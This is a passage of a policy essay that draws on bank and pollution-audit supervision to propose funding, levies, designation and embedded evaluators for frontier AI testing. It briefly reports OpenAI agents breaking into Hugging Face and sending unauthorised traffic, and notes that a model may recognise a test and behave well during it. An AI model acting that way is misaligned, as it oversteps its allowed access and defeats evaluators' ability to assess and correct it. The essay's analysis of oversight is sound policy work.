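| Flat fee from a pool | Agree the fee before testing starts | The cost of a new kind of test is hard to predict |
| Repeat checks | A second team repeats a fifth of the tests without warning | The developer must keep the same version available |
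| Pay for accuracy | Pay more to evaluators who find weaknesses that someone has planted | Nobody knows the full list of weaknesses in a real model |

Paying AI evaluators for accuracy would be the hardest part. The colleges could check an auditor's figure by measuring the dust in the chimney themselves, but if two AI evaluators both overlooked a dangerous ability, their results would agree, and a bonus for agreement would reward them both.

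Kalkar and colleagues suggest a way around this, borrowed from forensic laboratories. Organisers would mix simulated cases into an evaluator's normal work without identifying them. A fund could prepare a model with ten known weaknesses, send it out like any other and count how many each evaluator found. Kalkar and colleagues would not pay evaluators more for finding more failures in real models, since this would tempt them to exaggerate.

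The researchers tested the four parts together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Some evidence, though not from a random comparison, suggests that the accuracy payments helped in the second year. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on one another, because a randomly assigned auditor will still invent readings if the fee doesn't cover the laboratory bill, and a well-paid auditor can still take a bribe if nobody checks their work. A testing body that copied only random assignment, the cheapest part, could not cite the Gujarat results as evidence that its approach would work.

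The experiment also did not test a fund that depends on the companies under inspection, because the researchers had raised the money in the pool themselves. The regulator could punish polluters, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants at least once. Honest reports therefore gave plant owners a reason to clean up. AI developers would have less reason to respond to an honest report from a body that could only advise them.

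### A fund that assigns evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund that would be a permanent version of the Gujarat pool. Developers would pay in advance, with charges based on how much evaluation their models are likely to need. A separately governed administrator would manage the money and assign evaluators through an independent committee. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the fund.

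The administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

1. ordinary evaluations, including continued monitoring
2. a protected reserve for repeat tests and incidents, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block
3. shared methods, training and grants for new evaluators
4. public reports that combine the findings
5. administration, security, appeals and audits of the fund

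The reserve matters most for limiting the developer's influence over testing. If a developer disputed a bad result, the fund could pay a second evaluator to repeat the test without asking the developer for more money. It could do the same if a good result looked suspicious, even if the developer and the first evaluator were both happy with it.

Evaluators would receive their pay in stages, for example when they finished collecting data, handed over their evidence and submitted the final assessment. To be paid, they would have to use certified staff and follow the plan they had agreed in advance. Their pay would not depend on the result, which the administrator would not see.

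That protects evaluators from developers, but it gives the administrator a lot of power. An administrator who wanted to please a president or a large developer could keep choosing evaluators who were usually lenient, without reading any findings. Kalkar and colleagues would allow rotation among qualified evaluators or competitive bids, with quality judged before price. The Gujarat system suggests that a random draw would be safer whenever several evaluators are good enough, because the administrator would not choose among them.

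A publicly accountable body would also approve the fund's budget and fees. The SEC does this for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies and is funded by those companies and by brokers. Politicians could still pressure the body that approves the budget. To make this harder, a law could let the budget rise automatically with the number of models that need testing.

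Nguyen and colleagues would not let AI companies pay for safety specifications. The fund could stay within that limit by spending its account for shared methods on software and training, with public or charitable money paying the people who set the pass mark.

### The Office of Thrift Supervision

Compulsory fees can still cause problems if companies can choose which public body to pay. The US Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) oversaw savings banks, known as thrifts, and depended on the fees it charged them. A bank could switch to another supervisor, and pay its fees there instead, by changing its charter (its operating licence).

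Washington Mutual, the largest thrift, supplied 12% to 15% of the Office of Thrift Supervision's revenue, according to the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. In an email, the head of the office, John Reich, called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent". Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in US history.

Bank supervisors funded by fees also competed for the firms that paid them. In March 2007 Countrywide, one of the biggest US mortgage lenders, switched its federal supervisor from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). Countrywide executives later told the Washington Post that the OTS had presented itself as the less antagonistic of the two. Congress voted to abolish the OTS in 2010.

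The danger came from letting firms choose the supervisor they paid. Fees alone can't explain it, because they also funded the Comptroller's office. Brokers pay fees to FINRA too, but most have no other body to join.

American AI law could easily give developers the same choice of regulator. If several states approved evaluators, accepted one another's approvals and kept the fees, a developer could go to the most lenient state, and a state that lost a large developer would lose revenue. To prevent this, a law could make every developer pay the same amount into one national fund, regardless of which authority oversaw the developer.

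### A levy of $80 million

A frontier testing body would depend on even fewer companies than the OTS did. Suppose a law required five developers to contribute a total of $80 million a year in proportion to their AI revenue. That total is roughly the higher estimate of the British institute's budget. The revenues in this table are invented.

| Developer | Annual AI revenue | Share of levy | Payment | Payment if A leaves |
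|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | 38% | $30 million | None |
| B | $50 billion | 31% | $25 million | $40 million |
| C | $25 billion | 16% | $12.5 million | $20 million |
| D | $15 billion | 9% | $7.5 million | $12 million |
| E | $10 billion | 6% | $5 million | $8 million |
| Total | $160 billion | 100% | $80 million | $80 million |

Each developer pays 50 cents for every $1,000 of revenue, which would be a small expense for any of them. The problem is that the testing body depends heavily on Developer A, whose share of the budget is more than twice the share that Washington Mutual paid of the Office of Thrift Supervision's. If A left and the rate stayed the same, the testing body would lose $30 million and perhaps a third of its staff. If the other four developers made up the difference, their rate would rise to 80 cents and B alone would provide half the budget.

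The law can make it hard for a company to stop funding tests by charging a levy on every company that sells a frontier model in the country. A company would then have to give up that market to escape the levy. The testing body could still lose a payer if a company merged with another, went bankrupt or moved its business abroad.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose two other safeguards for their levy. No contributor could provide more than 20% of the money, and contributors would have to commit two years' funding before the body they pay for published its first judgement. That body would judge companies' answers about who can stop a dangerous model, but the same rules could apply to one that tests models.

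With only five developers, a strict 20% cap would force each to pay $16 million. Developer E would pay 0.16% of its revenue, six times Developer A's rate. If one developer left, the other four could not provide the full budget without exceeding the cap. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly avoid this by also charging asset owners, such as funds that invest in AI companies.

Public money could fill the gap instead. If the law kept the original rate but limited each payment to $16 million, A and B would pay $16 million each, and C, D and E would pay the amounts in the table. Together the companies would pay $57 million, and the government would provide the other $23 million. If A left, the testing body would lose $16 million a year, a fifth of its budget. A minister who wanted to punish the testers could cut the government's share, but that share would be less than a third of the budget.

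The two-year commitment works best if developers pay in advance. If A had paid $32 million and left after six months, the testing body would still have $24 million of A's money for the next 18 months. That would give legislators time to change the formula before anyone lost a job. But the dependence can return when the commitment runs out. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

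A real levy would also need reliable revenue figures. Privately held AI developers generally give investors and the press unaudited figures, and many of these are annualised, meaning a recent month's revenue is multiplied by twelve. A developer that sold $5 billion of services in December could report annualised revenue of $60 billion even if it sold only $40 billion that year. If A's true figure were $40 billion, its share of the uncapped levy would fall from $30 million to about $23 million, and the other developers would owe the difference. The law should therefore use audited revenue from the previous year. It would also have to define AI revenue for companies like Google, which sells AI as part of many other products.

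## How large banks are chosen and supervised, and what carries over to AI

Since the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors have developed a way to identify the firms that most need oversight. Their method is more careful than a levy in proportion to revenue, which is based on the assumption that the richest developer needs the most oversight. A testing body could borrow several of the tools that bank supervisors use to monitor the firms they identify.

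### Harm to people who never dealt with the bank

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The next day the Reserve Primary Fund, which held $785 million of Lehman's debt, announced that its shares were worth less than the dollar investors had paid for them. Investors pulled their money out of similar funds, which then cut back the short-term loans that many ordinary companies used to pay wages and suppliers. Even companies that had never done business with Lehman could struggle to borrow that week.

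When a bank fails, its owners lose their own money but don't pay for the damage to others, so they have too little reason to prevent that damage. Governments therefore supervise the largest banks more closely and make them hold more capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

A frontier developer could also hurt outsiders by going bankrupt. Hospitals that booked appointments through its model might lose the service overnight. But many could switch to a rival's model within weeks, and nobody would lose their savings.

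The worse harm could come from a financially healthy developer. If a criminal gang uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, patients are harmed by a product that worked as its developer built it. OpenAI was solvent when its models broke into Hugging Face in July. The reason for closer supervision still applies, because the victims had no dealings with the firm. But the main remedy for banks, requiring them to hold capital, doesn't carry over. Capital protects outsiders by keeping a bank solvent, and a developer with $100 billion in reserve could still release the same model.

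### The Basel Committee's score

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, published its method for identifying "global systemically important banks" in 2011 and has revised it since. The method scores banks on five equally weighted categories.

| Category | Main indicators |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, including commitments that don't appear on the balance sheet |
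| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms; securities issued |
| Substitutability | Payments, assets held for clients, underwriting, trading volume |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, assets that are hard to value, securities held for trading or sale |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities outside the home country |

The calculation has four steps:

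1. Supervisors collect the figures from the world's largest 75 or so banks.
2. They divide each bank's figure by the total for the sample and multiply by 10,000. A bank with €3 trillion of the sample's €100 trillion in exposures scores 300 for size.
3. They combine the indicators within each category, using fixed weights. They cap the substitutability score at 500, because a few banks dominate payments and the safekeeping of assets.
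4. They average the five categories and place the bank in a bucket.

A bank that scored 300, 250, 400, 350 and 200 in the five categories would have an overall score of 300.

| Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

Risk-weighted assets are a bank's assets adjusted for how risky each one is. If the example bank had €1 trillion of them, it would need €15 billion of extra capital. The larger jump to the last bucket discourages banks from growing into it. The 2025 list included 29 banks, with JPMorgan Chase highest at 2.5%.

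Supervisors can adjust a result by judgement, but the published formula mostly determines it, and banks respond to the formula. Some shrink their trading positions in December because the scores rely heavily on year-end figures. In 2024 the Committee proposed using averages over the year instead. A bank with a low score can still do wider harm. Silicon Valley Bank was far from qualifying for the list when its failure in 2023 set off panic at other banks.

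### Scoring three invented developers

Suppose eight companies build frontier models. Alder runs the most popular chatbot. Birch sells agents to hospitals and utilities. Cedar is a well-funded new company with hardly any customers. It has just trained a model that can break into the control systems of power stations, and only Cedar's staff use that model.

The table gives each company's share of the total for all eight, using indicators adapted from Basel's and leaving out the cap.

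| Category | Adapted indicator | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Computing power used to serve customers | 40% | 15% | 1% |
| Interconnectedness | Other companies' products that run on its models | 30% | 25% | 1% |
| Substitutability | Essential services that couldn't switch within a month | 20% | 35% | 0% |
| Complexity | Hours that agents work without supervision | 30% | 20% | 2% |
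| Cross-border activity | Users outside the home country | 45% | 10% | 1% |
| Score | Average share × 10,000 | 3,300 | 2,100 | 100 |

Alder and Birch both score far above Basel's highest bucket. A regulator could easily fix this by setting higher cutoffs. Basel's cutoff of 130 is close to the average score of about 133 among 75 banks, but the average among eight developers is 1,250.

The most serious failure is leaving out Cedar, which falls below even the original cutoff, though its model may be the most dangerous of all. The five indicators measure how many people depend on a company, not what its models can do.

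Adding a measure of capability wouldn't help much. Suppose the regulator replaced the complexity indicator with each developer's share of the sector's dangerous cyber capability, and gave Cedar 60% and Birch 5%. Cedar's score would rise to 1,260, but Birch's would still be 1,800, because the score is an average and Cedar's other four indicators are low. Dangerous capability needs a separate trigger that brings a developer under supervision whatever its score.

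Two other parts of the method carry over poorly to AI. The scores are relative, so if every developer's models became twice as dangerous in a year, no score would change. The surcharge has no obvious equivalent, because extra capital can't absorb the damage from an attack on a power station. A regulator could use the score to decide how much testing or security a developer needs, but it would have to justify those requirements separately.

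The formula is most useful for finding developers whose sudden closure would disrupt essential services. For that purpose it puts Alder and Birch in roughly the right place.

### Why MetLife escaped designation

The United States can also bring financial firms other than banks under closer supervision. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which the Treasury secretary chairs. The council can designate a firm for supervision by the Federal Reserve with a two-thirds vote that includes the secretary's. It must conclude that the firm's financial distress, or the nature, size or mix of its activities, could threaten US financial stability.

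The firm gets written reasons and can request a hearing. It can then sue, and a judge decides whether the council acted arbitrarily.

The council designated four firms, the last of them the insurer MetLife, in December 2014. It relied on the first ground, distress. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer rescinded the designation for three main reasons:

- The council's published guidance said it would consider how vulnerable a firm was to distress. With MetLife it assumed the distress and looked only at the consequences, without admitting that it had changed its approach.
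- It described how MetLife's failure might hurt other firms but didn't estimate how much they would lose, or show that the losses would seriously damage the economy.
- It refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife.

The council's defenders reasonably replied that nobody can put a reliable probability on the collapse of a large insurer, and that AIG had looked healthy not long before its rescue in 2008. The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018. By the end of that year the council had released the other three firms, leaving no firms supervised by this route. The council tightened its framework in 2023 and in 2026 proposed undoing part of that change (Mehta, 2026, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*).

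An agency that designated AI developers could lose in court in the same way. Suppose its guidance covers any model that completes at least 60 of 100 simulated attacks, and it designates a developer whose model completes 45 because the next version will probably do better. Even if that prediction is sensible, the developer could argue in court that the agency ignored its own rule. The agency would do better to publish a second rule for models that are improving quickly.

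It would also need to give written reasons that estimate the harm it expects and the cost to the developer, and let the developer contest them before someone independent. It could publish the criteria and keep the test questions secret.

The EU's AI Act has most of these elements. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and can later ask the Commission to reconsider. For models below this threshold, the Commission can use other criteria listed in the Act, such as the number of business users.

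The White House, by contrast, planned to show the framework required by the June executive order only to the companies taking part, Axios reported in August in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, objected that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). Secrecy matters less while the scheme is voluntary. If it became compulsory, a developer outside the process could hardly make MetLife's best argument, because it wouldn't know the agency's own rules.

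The Financial Stability Oversight Council's process would be hard to copy for AI because it is slow. The council studied MetLife for well over a year before designating it for stricter supervision, and a leading AI developer might release half a dozen models in that time. A law could let a designation take effect at once and guarantee a hearing within weeks. It could also have the agency designate developers instead of individual models, so that the agency didn't have to start again with each release.

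### Stress tests

In a stress test, a supervisor invents a severe recession and calculates how much each bank would lose in it. US regulators tested the 19 largest American bank holding companies this way in early 2009, published the results, and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. The Federal Reserve now runs such tests regularly. In its 2025 scenario, unemployment reached 10% and house prices fell by a third. The 22 banks in the test would have lost more than $550 billion, and their combined capital ratio would have dropped from 13.4% to 11.6%, far above the 4.5% minimum. Each bank's result helps determine how much capital it must hold.

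Testing every bank against the same scenario shows whether they would all get into trouble at the same time. AI testers mostly examine one model at a time. The nearest equivalent would be to take a jailbreak that works on one company's model and try it on every other leading model in the same week, recording how many it works on and how long each developer takes to fix the problem. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US centre both have access to models from several companies, so they could start without a new law.

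A good test result would prove less about an AI model than it does about a bank. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is "very difficult" to make test results informative outside the specific settings used. A supervisor can subtract a bank's losses from its capital because both are in dollars, but nobody has a similar unit for how much danger an AI developer can absorb.

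AI tests also become outdated. The British institute's staff expected to use their most advanced cyber test for months. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra beat it in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 of computing. To make its test harder, the institute has to build a harder target, whereas the Federal Reserve can make the hypothetical recession in its next stress test harsher by changing some numbers.

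### Plans for orderly failure

Large banks must write plans, known as living wills, for how they could go bankrupt without a public rescue or a wider panic. The plans explain which parts of the bank could be sold, which must keep running, and how those parts would get cash. In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation rejected the plans of five large US banks. Wells Fargo's second attempt also failed, and that December the regulators barred it from setting up international banking units or buying non-bank subsidiaries until it produced a better plan.

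An AI developer would need a plan to keep its model running if the company goes bankrupt, so that customers have time to move to another model. It would also need a plan to switch the model off quickly if it turns out to be dangerous, even though the same customers depend on it. Birch's plan might therefore keep an older, safer version ready for hospitals, so that Birch could withdraw the new one within an hour without the hospitals having to cancel appointments.

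Mehta proposes plans for emergency shutdown and retirement, and argues that companies' own policies now cover less of this than they used to. Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy included commitments to pause, but the company replaced them in 2026 with safety roadmaps and risk reports. Nobody has a workable plan for withdrawing a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Resident examiners and embedded evaluators

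Most bank inspectors visit and leave, but the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has long kept resident examiners at the largest banks all year. They read internal reports, question staff and go to meetings, so they can see a problem as it develops.

Examiners can still miss risks that a bank doesn't report. In 2012, about 65 of them worked on site at JPMorgan Chase. A Senate subcommittee later found that the bank had left a fast-growing portfolio of credit derivatives out of its reports to the agency. Examiners learned from the press how large the bets were, and the bank eventually lost more than $6 billion on them.

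Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent when he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026. He promised outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access" to check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

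The case for placing evaluators inside AI companies is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened earlier in development. An outsider with access only to the final version also can't tell whether a company's monitoring covers all the copies it runs internally. Apollo is an evaluation group that wants to do this work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face example supports its point.

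By early December both companies had made a start.

- Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An open letter from a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties.
- On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also named SecureBio as an evaluator.
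- On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

Their position is much weaker than a bank examiner's.

| | Resident examiner | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to send them | A public supervisor | The developer |
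| Who pays | The supervisor, from compulsory fees on banks | The developer, or the evaluator's own funders |
| Access to records | A legal right | Whatever the agreement allows |
| Power after a bad finding | The supervisor can order changes | The evaluator can report it |
| Publication | Findings are mostly confidential | METR will publish its assessments of Anthropic |

Gyges thinks METR cannot check Anthropic because it has too few staff, its people have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. METR disclosed the ties, and better conflict-of-interest rules could deal with them. The objection about revocation is harder to answer, because an evaluator that expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften it, even if its staff are honest.

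Evaluators also need employees to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it described as breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. US law forbids banks to punish employees for telling a banking regulator about a possible violation of the law. California's SB 53 protects some AI staff who report serious dangers to public officials or managers, but not those who report them to an outside evaluator such as METR.

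AI evaluators do better than bank examiners only in publishing their findings. A reader may learn more about Anthropic from METR than a depositor can learn about a bank from its examiners. Governments could combine the strengths of both systems by giving evaluators a legal right of access and protecting staff who speak to them, while letting the evaluators keep publishing.

### BCCI and the problem of divided supervision

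A firm that operates in many countries has a home supervisor where it is based and host supervisors in the other countries. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) exploited the gaps between its supervisors.

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had its holding company in Luxembourg and its two main subsidiaries in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, but managers ran much of the business from London. The bank operated in about 70 countries and did nearly all its business outside Luxembourg, yet Luxembourg's small supervisory agency was responsible for the parent company. Until 1987 the two main subsidiaries had different auditors, so neither auditor could easily see losses that BCCI moved to the other subsidiary.

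In 1987, supervisors from several countries formed a group to share information about BCCI, but each still relied on what the bank chose to show it. Regulators in several countries shut the bank down on 5 July 1991, after its auditors reported fraud on a huge scale.

The Basel Committee responded in 1992 with four minimum standards:

1. A capable home authority supervises the whole of an international bank.
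2. Both the home and the host authority consent before the bank opens abroad.
3. The home authority has a right to information from the bank's foreign offices.
4. If any of these conditions isn't met, the host can restrict the bank's operations or forbid them.

The fourth gives hosts some leverage. Since 2009, the largest international banks have also had colleges of supervisors, in which the home authority brings the main hosts together to compare what they know and plan joint work. A college generally can't overrule its members, so a home authority may still be able to hide bad news about a national champion.

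### Washington's request to go before Britain

American authorities are the home authorities for most frontier developers, and Britain is an important host. In September 2026 the two governments clashed over Washington's request that US testers see new models first.

Politico first reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from a UK agency, citing a person with knowledge of the matter and a senior US official (enikos.gr, *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The US official said Washington wanted to secure American systems first and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model" (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg (*Donald Trump tells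 OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

The request concerned the order of testing, and Britain could still test later, though some coverage made it sound like a ban. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without British testing on 1 September, several weeks before the report. The government's wishes could plausibly explain this, but neither company has confirmed it. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs this in a letter described in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

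The June executive order had pointed in this direction. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes part of the order as an exclusive preview for the US government.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). When reporters asked Narayan, the British AI minister, whether the restored access would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). The institute has had access so far. OpenAI confirmed in December that the institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, TRT Haber reported.

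The order of testing matters because developers rarely move launch dates. Suppose a developer gives testers a model 30 days before launch, and US testers go first and take 25 days. British testers would then have five days to find out whether it could attack the systems that pay pensions. If both teams started on the first day, each would have 30 days.

Washington had a reason that bank supervisors usually lack. An attacker could use a model that finds software flaws, so a government may reasonably want to repair its own systems before anyone else gets a copy. This is a weaker reason to withhold the model from a close ally with good security. The same reasoning also supports giving Britain early access, since it needs time to make repairs too.

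If Britain were hosting a foreign bank, its regulator could threaten to restrict the bank, but the AI Security Institute can rely only on goodwill. The closest it has to a home-host arrangement is an April 2024 agreement in which, it says, the British and American institutes promised to test models jointly and share access. The agreement didn't stop the US government from making its request two years later.

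Britain has also looked for other partners. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said in April that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. Those countries could form something like a supervisory college and jointly require that a model sold in their markets reach their testers at the same time as the home country's. Together they are a large market, so developers would have a reason to press Washington to agree.

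### A macro-prudential system for AI

Mehta goes furthest in applying bank supervision to AI. Bank supervisors use micro-prudential tools to keep each bank sound and macro-prudential tools to deal with risks that build up across many banks at once. Most AI testing is micro-prudential. Mehta proposes macro-prudential tools for models that developers use internally.

In one layer of the system, developers, evaluators and outside researchers would report dangerous findings to a government clearinghouse, which would send each one to a group of specialists with a response already prepared. The clearinghouse would also notice if the same type of jailbreak worked on two companies' models, a pattern neither company could see alone.

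The other layer would set requirements with three measures. The first, effective compute-at-risk, multiplies a model's training compute by two scores from 0 to 1, one for how autonomously it acts and one for how many people and systems it can reach. The second counts the hours experts have spent attacking the model, and gives more weight to independent testers and to those with deeper access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by independent testers using only the ordinary interface would count as 200, which is less than the credit for 250 hours by testers who could examine the model's inner workings. The third scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

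The example of the invented developers shows a weakness in the first measure. Suppose Alder's chatbot took 5 units of computing power to train and scores 0.4 for autonomy and 0.9 for reach. Multiplying these gives 1.8. Cedar's secret model took 4 units and scores 0.9 for autonomy but only 0.01 for reach, which gives 0.036. Mehta anticipates this and sets a small minimum for the reach of any very capable model. With a minimum of 0.1, Cedar's result rises to 0.36, which is still a fifth of Alder's. Mehta's better safeguard is a separate trigger that tightens controls as soon as a model crosses a danger threshold, regardless of its other numbers.

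Mehta would also tighten requirements when capabilities across the industry are rising quickly and relax them in calmer periods. Banks have a similar rule for credit booms. But the bad loans from a credit boom eventually disappear, while a model that can attack a power station keeps that ability when progress slows. Mehta argues that rules which sometimes relax are more likely to survive a change of government. He may be right, but regulators should relax only the paperwork and keep the controls on dangerous models.

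Mehta acknowledges several limits. Nobody can audit a model's capability the way accountants audit a bank's balance sheet, and no market constantly reprices a model's danger as investors do a bank's risk. A central bank can lend to a bank that runs out of cash, but there is no such rescue once a dangerous model has spread. The measures might also give false assurance by looking more exact than they are. The paper contains no experiments, and Mehta treats its numbers as something for a pilot to calibrate or disprove.

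A second paper, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), raises doubts about relying on warnings at all. Nagaraj and Lee, economists in the Federal Reserve system writing in a personal capacity, model many AI agents that share one underlying model. If ten hospitals each use a different model, and each model has a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year, all ten hospitals will almost never fail together. If they share one model, there is a 1% chance that all ten fail together that year. Adding an eleventh hospital with the same model does not spread the risk.

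They conclude mathematically that when the harm is irreversible, monitoring can't remove this shared danger and only prevention can, for example by limiting how many institutions depend on one model. Part of that conclusion follows from their assumption that no reviewer can stop the irreversible action in time, and their figures are illustrative. The concern about shared models doesn't depend on that assumption, though, and regulators can look into it without any of Mehta's three measures. Hospitals, banks and utilities could tell their own regulators which models they rely on and how long they would need to replace them. This would also supply the substitutability figures needed to score Alder and Birch.

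## Whether supervisors act on the problems they find

If a health regulator learns that ten hospitals depend on one model, it still has to act on that information. People who want stronger oversight of AI disagree about whether finding problems or acting on them is harder.

Some would spend money on better tests first, because a model may recognise a test and behave well during it, and testers can't act on a danger they miss, however much authority they have. Others, including Rosenbacke and colleagues, think supervisors usually know enough to act but lack the authority or the will to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues wouldn't trust any power to stop a model until somebody had used or tested that power.

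OpenAI's trouble with its agents in 2026 lends some support to both better tests and rules requiring follow-up. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May, but the company didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A better test might have made the danger clear in May, and so might a rule requiring somebody to explain the traffic within a week.

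The history of bank supervision is the best place to see whether supervisors act on the problems they find, because bank supervisors keep dated records of their findings and a bank failure shows which ones mattered.

### What examiners knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) held deposits for technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Ninety-four percent of its deposits were uninsured, according to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

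The Federal Reserve, the main federal supervisor of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), published a review seven weeks after the bank failed. Michael Barr, who led the review, wrote in its cover letter that supervisors had "failed to take forceful enough action" (Federal Reserve (2023)). According to the *Executive Summary*, SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had marked 12 of them for immediate attention, and the oldest dated from June 2019.

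| Date | What examiners saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2022 | Weak management of interest rate risk | Gave written or spoken advice, with no formal finding until November 2022 |
| November 2021 | Basic weaknesses in the bank's plans for meeting withdrawals | Issued six findings but kept the liquidity rating satisfactory |
| May 2022 | Ineffective board oversight, risk management and internal audit | Issued three urgent findings |
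| From July 2022 | Repeated failures of the bank's own liquidity stress test, in breach of Fed rules | Treated the shortfall as an operational problem |
| August 2022 | Management below the required standard | Downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017 |
| December 2022 | $49 billion in net client withdrawals that year | Sent a memo to senior officials |

After the August downgrade, officials began to draft an agreement that would commit the bank to fixing its problems. They spent more than seven months on it, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

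The reviewers could not identify a single cause for the delays. The San Francisco Fed had the authority to lower SVB's ratings, but in practice it sought agreement from staff at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington. Those staff also graded the San Francisco Fed's work, which gave its supervisors a reason to defer to them. The Board staff rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022.

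The bank's growth caused another delay. When SVB passed $100 billion in assets in 2021, a new, larger team took over its supervision. By that autumn the team was considering a "deficient" rating for the bank's governance. It held off, partly because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier.

SVB had no chief risk officer from April 2022, but supervisors decided not to cite it for a violation because it was looking for one, according to Davis Polk's *Federal Reserve and FDIC reports*.

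Most of this supports those who blame a lack of will, but the examiners' tests were poor too. A standard measure of stable funding counted SVB's large uninsured deposits as "core" deposits, so the bank's funding looked safe when it was its greatest weakness. About a dozen of the 31 findings concerned computer systems and data security, and only one concerned interest rates. A witness argued in testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examiners already had considerable tools but needed to direct them at the core risks to a bank's finances. Better measurement would have helped with interest rates but was less necessary for liquidity, on which examiners already had six findings 16 months before the run.

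### Did a change of policy cause the delays?

Examiners told the Fed's reviewers that after 2018 they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, though no written policy required this. In 2021 they told SVB to expect a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action, about its information technology, but they dropped the idea because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it. Barr's review listed the shift in supervision and the looser rules for banks of SVB's size among four main factors in the failure.

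In 2026 Michelle Bowman, who now heads supervision at the Fed, hired a consulting firm, Starling, to review the case again, and it reached a different conclusion. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports the initial findings, which Bowman announced in September. Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known about the main weaknesses by March 2022. It blamed the delay on unclear authority and a longstanding "culture of risk aversion", in which some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain of being right. It found that the delay was not caused by the 2018 changes or by any directive from Barr's predecessor, Randal Quarles, who had left the post in October 2021.

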